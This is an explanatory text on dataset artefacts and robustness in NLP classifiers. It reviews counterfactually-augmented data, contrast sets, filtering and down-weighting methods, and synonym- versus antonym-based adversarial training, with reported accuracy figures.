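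Gardner et al. (2020) built contrast sets for ten datasets by making small edits to test examples. Each edit usually took one to three minutes. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. People did about equally well on both, at 94.3% and 93.9%. BERT got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews.

BERT's error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error, so it hardly ever got both versions wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, a model that gets only one right must have given both the same answer. BERT therefore gave the same answer before and after an edit that reversed the reviewer's opinion for roughly 22% of the reviews.

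### Training on both versions

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit 2,440 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes.

Suppose the word "horror" appears in ten training reviews, eight of them negative. An editor can reverse a review's opinion without changing "horror", so the ten edited copies keep the word, and eight of them are positive. Across all 20 reviews, the word now appears ten times with each label and no longer predicts the label. In the original data, "horror" was in fact associated with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones.

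Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on different mixtures of these reviews. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a weight for each word, much like the toy classifier that scored "delightful" and "slow". The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
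| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on the edited ones. An SVM trained only on edited reviews did poorly on the originals, presumably in part because words like "horror" predicted the opposite sentiment in the edited set. Training on both fixed most of this, though accuracy on ordinary reviews was one or two points lower than with the same number of training reviews, all originals. BERT trained only on originals did much better than the SVM on edited reviews, perhaps because these correlations didn't hold in its pretraining data.

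The edited test reviews are slightly too easy for models trained on edited reviews, because the same group of workers wrote both sets and a model could learn their editing habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. With equal amounts of training data, including the edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Kaushik and colleagues ran no attacks, so it is unclear whether these models were also harder to fool.

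### How often an edit should change the label

*Competency Problems*, by Gardner and colleagues, treats every correlation between a single word and a label as an artefact, and proves a theorem about when edits remove such correlations. The theorem concerns a dataset made only of edited texts and depends on two quantities for each word. The first, s, is the probability that the label changed during editing, given that the edited text contains the word. The second, e, is the probability that the edit added the word to a text that lacked it or removed it entirely from one that had it.

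The theorem assumes that these quantities and the words themselves are all independent of one another. It then says that a word is evenly split between two labels in the edited data only if one of three things is true:

- the word was evenly split to begin with
- s = ½, so the label changes half the time
- e = 1, so every edit flips the word

A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of original texts containing the word that have the label "positive". Among edited texts that kept the word, a fraction s changed label, so the positive share becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which equals ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½). Texts that gained the word during editing came from texts without it. In Gardner and colleagues' sampling model, the bias affects only texts that contain the word, so those without it are evenly split and remain so after editing. If w is the share of edited texts containing the word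 that already had it, the new positive share p′ satisfies

p′ − ½ = w (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

The right side is zero if p = ½, s = ½, or w = 0, and w is zero only when every edit flips the word.

Suppose 80% of the texts with a certain word are positive, and the editors never add or remove that word. If no edit changes the label, the share stays at 80% in the edited texts. If every edit changes the label, the share falls to 20%, so the word predicts a negative label as strongly as it used to predict a positive one. The artefact disappears only if half the edits change the label. Flipping every word isn't realistic, because the editor would have to add every missing word to every text.

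Kaushik and colleagues changed the label in every edited review, which seems to conflict with this, but they trained on the originals and edits together. When both sets are the same size and the word stays in place, the average lean is (1 − s)(p − ½), which is zero only when s = 1. Changing the label in half the edits would leave the combined share at 65% in this example. The right rate therefore depends on whether the originals stay in the training set, and a team that uses the theorem's rate but keeps its originals will remove only part of the bias.

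Gardner and colleagues compared the theorem with two of the contrast sets. One was for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. Some edits changed the answer and others didn't, and the median word had a label-change rate of 0.429. By the formula, a word that no edit touches should keep only about 14% of its original bias towards one answer. Many words in the original questions were biased in this way, but the test for artefacts flagged almost none in the edited questions. However, the BoolQ contrast set has only 339 edited questions, so the test could easily miss a mild bias.

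On IMDB, where the rate was 1.00, the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals. The formula predicts this for words like "horror", whose lean reverses without getting weaker. Words like "great" keep their original lean, because whether editors add or delete them depends on the review's label, which breaks the independence assumption. "Great" was among the words that Kaushik and colleagues' workers most often removed when making a review negative and most often inserted when making one positive.

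Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't realistically meet their assumptions, and they offer the result as a guide for monitoring edits rather than a guarantee. They also compared only word counts, and didn't train a model on the edited texts to see whether it was less brittle.

### Why the edits helped less in NLI

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI pairs, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to produce a version for each of the other two labels. This weakened the best-known artefact, that the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. A classifier given only the hypotheses and trained on 8,300 original pairs labelled 60.2% of the original test pairs correctly. When the 8,300 training pairs included edited ones, its accuracy fell to 44.0%, much closer to the 34.7% from always guessing the most common label.

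Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether models trained on this cleaner data do better on other datasets. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, the edited data gave no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. It did give better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, as almost any larger dataset would.

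RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited data than after training on ordinary data, or even on the 1,700 starting pairs alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that this happens because editing one genuine clue makes the others look like artefacts. Suppose the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and a worker turns the true hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, just as "horror" did. The model therefore learns that "two" is uninformative, although changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

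To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. These are its accuracies on three types of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

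Training on one type of edit helped the model with that type and hurt it on the others. When Joshi and He kept the dataset the same size but included more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. But the workers' edits weren't varied enough for the gains to continue as the dataset grew, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data did better than the edited data.

The workers also kept using negation words to write contradictions. Most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions in the starting pairs, and adding the edited pairs made the imbalance worse. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

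In sentiment analysis, by contrast, the edits improved BERT's accuracy on every outside source that Kaushik and colleagues tried. This may be because a review usually states its opinion several times, so an editor has to change many of the genuine clues to change the label, whereas changing one word is often enough in an NLI pair.

### Discarding or down-weighting examples

Filtering a dataset costs less than paying people to edit it. Dataset cartography tracks a model during training and marks an example as "ambiguous" if the model's confidence in the right answer varies a lot across epochs. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous pairs from SNLI, balanced the labels and compared them with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous pairs had far fewer artefacts, including among common words that are only slightly associated with one label.

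This plausibly works because a pair that the model can label from one telltale word is easy to learn, so the model's confidence in it rises early and stays high. However, filtering can only remove texts. "Nobody" appears almost entirely in contradictions, so a strict filter would remove nearly every example of the word instead of adding ones with another label. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on ambiguous examples generalise better, but Gardner and colleagues' comparison only counted words.

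Du and colleagues keep all the examples but make some count for less. They score each word by the share of its examples that have its most common label, plus a small term for how often it occurs. An example that contains biased words gets the average of their scores, b, with an adjustment when the words conflict with another clue, the overlap between the two sentences. Its weight in training is

weight = 1 − β (b − b_min) / (b_max − b_min),

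where b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest scores among the biased examples. The constant β sets how severe the penalty is. With β = 0.4, the most biased example has a weight of 0.6, one halfway along the range has 0.8, and examples without biased words keep a weight of 1.

The gains were small but fairly consistent. BERT's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.2% on a set of deliberately difficult Chinese question pairs. For BERT trained on SNLI, accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, rose from 57.7% to 59.3%. Accuracy on ordinary test sets barely changed. Both of the harder test sets are fixed, and Du and colleagues didn't run an attack that searches for new weaknesses in the retrained model.

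Down-weighting might have only a small effect because it adds no counterexamples to the shortcut. If all 50 examples containing a word are labelled contradiction, reducing their weight to 0.6 weakens the training signal for the shortcut, but the word still predicts contradiction every time.

Removing single-word artefacts may also not be enough, because a dataset with few of them can still reward reliance on overlap between premise and hypothesis. By Du and colleagues' definition, only 0.25% of MultiNLI's training examples contain a biased word, compared with 4.84% of SNLI's. Yet BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 52.0% on HANS, barely above the 50% expected from guessing and worse than BERT trained on SNLI.

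### Edits by language models

Language models can write counterfactuals much faster than crowdworkers. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used one to write counterfactuals that change more of the text than minimal edits, which they considered too simple and too similar. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment accuracy on reviews like the original ones and on text from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than human edits. This fits Joshi and He's finding that more varied edits help.

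*SALAD* (2025) goes back to small edits. It first identifies the parts of speech that matter most to the label, then gives a language model the relevant words and prompts it to change as little as possible. The edited texts serve as negative examples in contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching texts similar vectors and non-matching texts different ones. For NLI, SALAD prompts only for changes between entailment and contradiction, leaving out the neutral label.

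Using a model to write counterfactuals is convenient, but it could easily create another artefact. The simplest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to add "not", and the crowdworkers' edits had already strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. When GPT-4 rewrote part of SNLI from scratch, the label could be predicted from its hypotheses alone more often than from the crowdworkers'. Anyone who uses model-written counterfactuals should therefore count how often words appear with each label before training.

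### Accuracy on new data isn't attack success

Almost all of this evidence is about accuracy on edited texts, difficult test sets or texts from a new source, but the claim that artefacts cause brittleness is about how often attacks succeed. A model that no longer relies on "horror" could do better on Yelp and still fail whenever TextFooler replaces a common word with a rare one.

Wang and colleagues used synonym swaps, such as replacing "bread" with "loaf", to find shortcuts, then trained models not to use them. They list better accuracy on challenging datasets, better transfer to new domains and fairer predictions as benefits. Repeating the synonym swaps on the retrained models would have tested more directly whether shortcuts make models vulnerable to adversarial examples.

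The NLI failure may be the best indirect evidence. Counterfactual training strengthened the link between negation and contradiction in the data, and it also made RoBERTa easier to mislead with the phrase "and false is not true", which works much like a universal trigger. The weakness grew with the artefact, as the shortcut explanation predicts. However, this is only one artefact, and nobody searched for the phrase that would mislead each model most.

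An ordinary word-swapping attack on Huang and colleagues' models would also help to show whether brittleness comes mainly from shortcuts or from unfamiliar words. Their edited training set contains about 4,800 distinct words, compared with 6,200 in an ordinary SNLI sample of the same size, because an edited pair repeats most of its original. The model trained on edited pairs should be easier to fool if attacks succeed mainly by using words it rarely saw in training, and harder to fool if they succeed mainly through shortcuts, at least where the edits weakened the shortcut.

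### Ignoring edits and responding to them

Adversarial training and counterfactual training push a model in opposite directions. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses one phrase to illustrate the failure each is meant to fix. BERT correctly classified "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. Changing "ultimately" to "lastly" made BERT's answer positive, though the opinion was the same. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" reversed the opinion, but BERT's answer stayed negative.

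Adding a copy of a training example with "lastly" and the old label trains the model to ignore a change, while adding one with "satisfying" and a new label trains it to respond to a change. In principle a model can learn both, because the changes involve different words. Problems arise when words treated as synonyms differ in meaning.

When TextFooler changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a positive review, training on the altered review with its old label teaches the classifier to treat the two words as equivalent. Suppose "baffling" occurs in nine negative training reviews and three positive ones, and the augmentation adds it to six more positive reviews. It now appears nine times with each label, so the classifier loses a genuine clue in the same way that it lost the misleading clue "horror".

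Morris and colleagues found a possible sign of this damage. Adding TextFooler's examples to the MR training set lowered BERT's clean accuracy, while adding examples from their stricter attack raised it slightly. Both effects were small. TextFooler also supplied about nine times as many examples, so the quality of the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

Methods that shift word vectors have a related problem. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, point out that a text with the opposite meaning can be closer to the original than a good paraphrase. In that case, a model that gives the same answer at every point within the paraphrase's distance of the original also gives that answer to the text with the opposite meaning, where it is wrong.

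Wang, Ding and colleagues looked for this effect with FreeLB, one of the methods that shift vectors during training. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler examples from IMDB from 88.7% to 91.9%, but lowered it on the IMDB contrast set from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, accuracy rose 7.5 points on TextFooler examples and fell 1.6 points on the contrast set. The losses are small, and the 2.1-point drop on IMDB amounts to only about ten of the 488 edited reviews. The study also measured accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples instead of running new attacks against each model.

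Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then attacked each model afresh in two ways. One attack swaps in synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The other replaces a single word with its antonym and succeeds if the answer stays the same. SAFER is a training method that randomly replaces words using lists of similar words, and A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates.

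| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER gave by far the best protection against synonym attacks but made both models worse at detecting antonyms. On the synonym attack alone, it would have looked like a clear success. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, which was too little to reveal the problem.

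Faulty synonyms may be part of the reason. The synonym lists came from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words are close together if they appear in similar contexts. Antonyms often appear in similar contexts too, so some of the "synonyms" in training could have been opposites. Chen and colleagues didn't compare these lists with ones that people had checked, so how much this mattered is unknown. They also assume that an antonym swap changes the right answer, which they admit isn't always true. This makes the absolute rates for antonyms unreliable, but it matters less when comparing models that faced the same attack.

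A2T reduced the success of synonym attacks by about a third or more and left that of antonym attacks almost unchanged, so protecting a model against synonym attacks doesn't have to make it less responsive. But A2T protected less than SAFER, and its figures come from single runs.

The "balanced" method in the last row trains on both kinds of edit. For each text x, it makes one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with antonyms, x_a, and adds this to the usual loss:

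α · d(x, x_s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a)).

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, and α and β weight the two terms. Minimising the first term moves the synonym version towards the original. Minimising the second moves the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original. With m = 1, an antonym version at a distance of 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.7β, and one at a distance of 1 adds nothing.

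Balanced training cut the success of antonym attacks by 17 to 22 points and made synonym attacks somewhat less successful, but it gave less than half as much protection against synonyms as SAFER. The antonym result may slightly overstate the benefit, because the attack takes its antonyms from WordNet and the training seems to use the same source. A model could do well by learning which pairs of words WordNet lists as opposites. Edits like the one in the film-maker example, which changed "fails miserably to create" to "creates a deep", would be a harder test because that pair doesn't appear in any list of antonyms.
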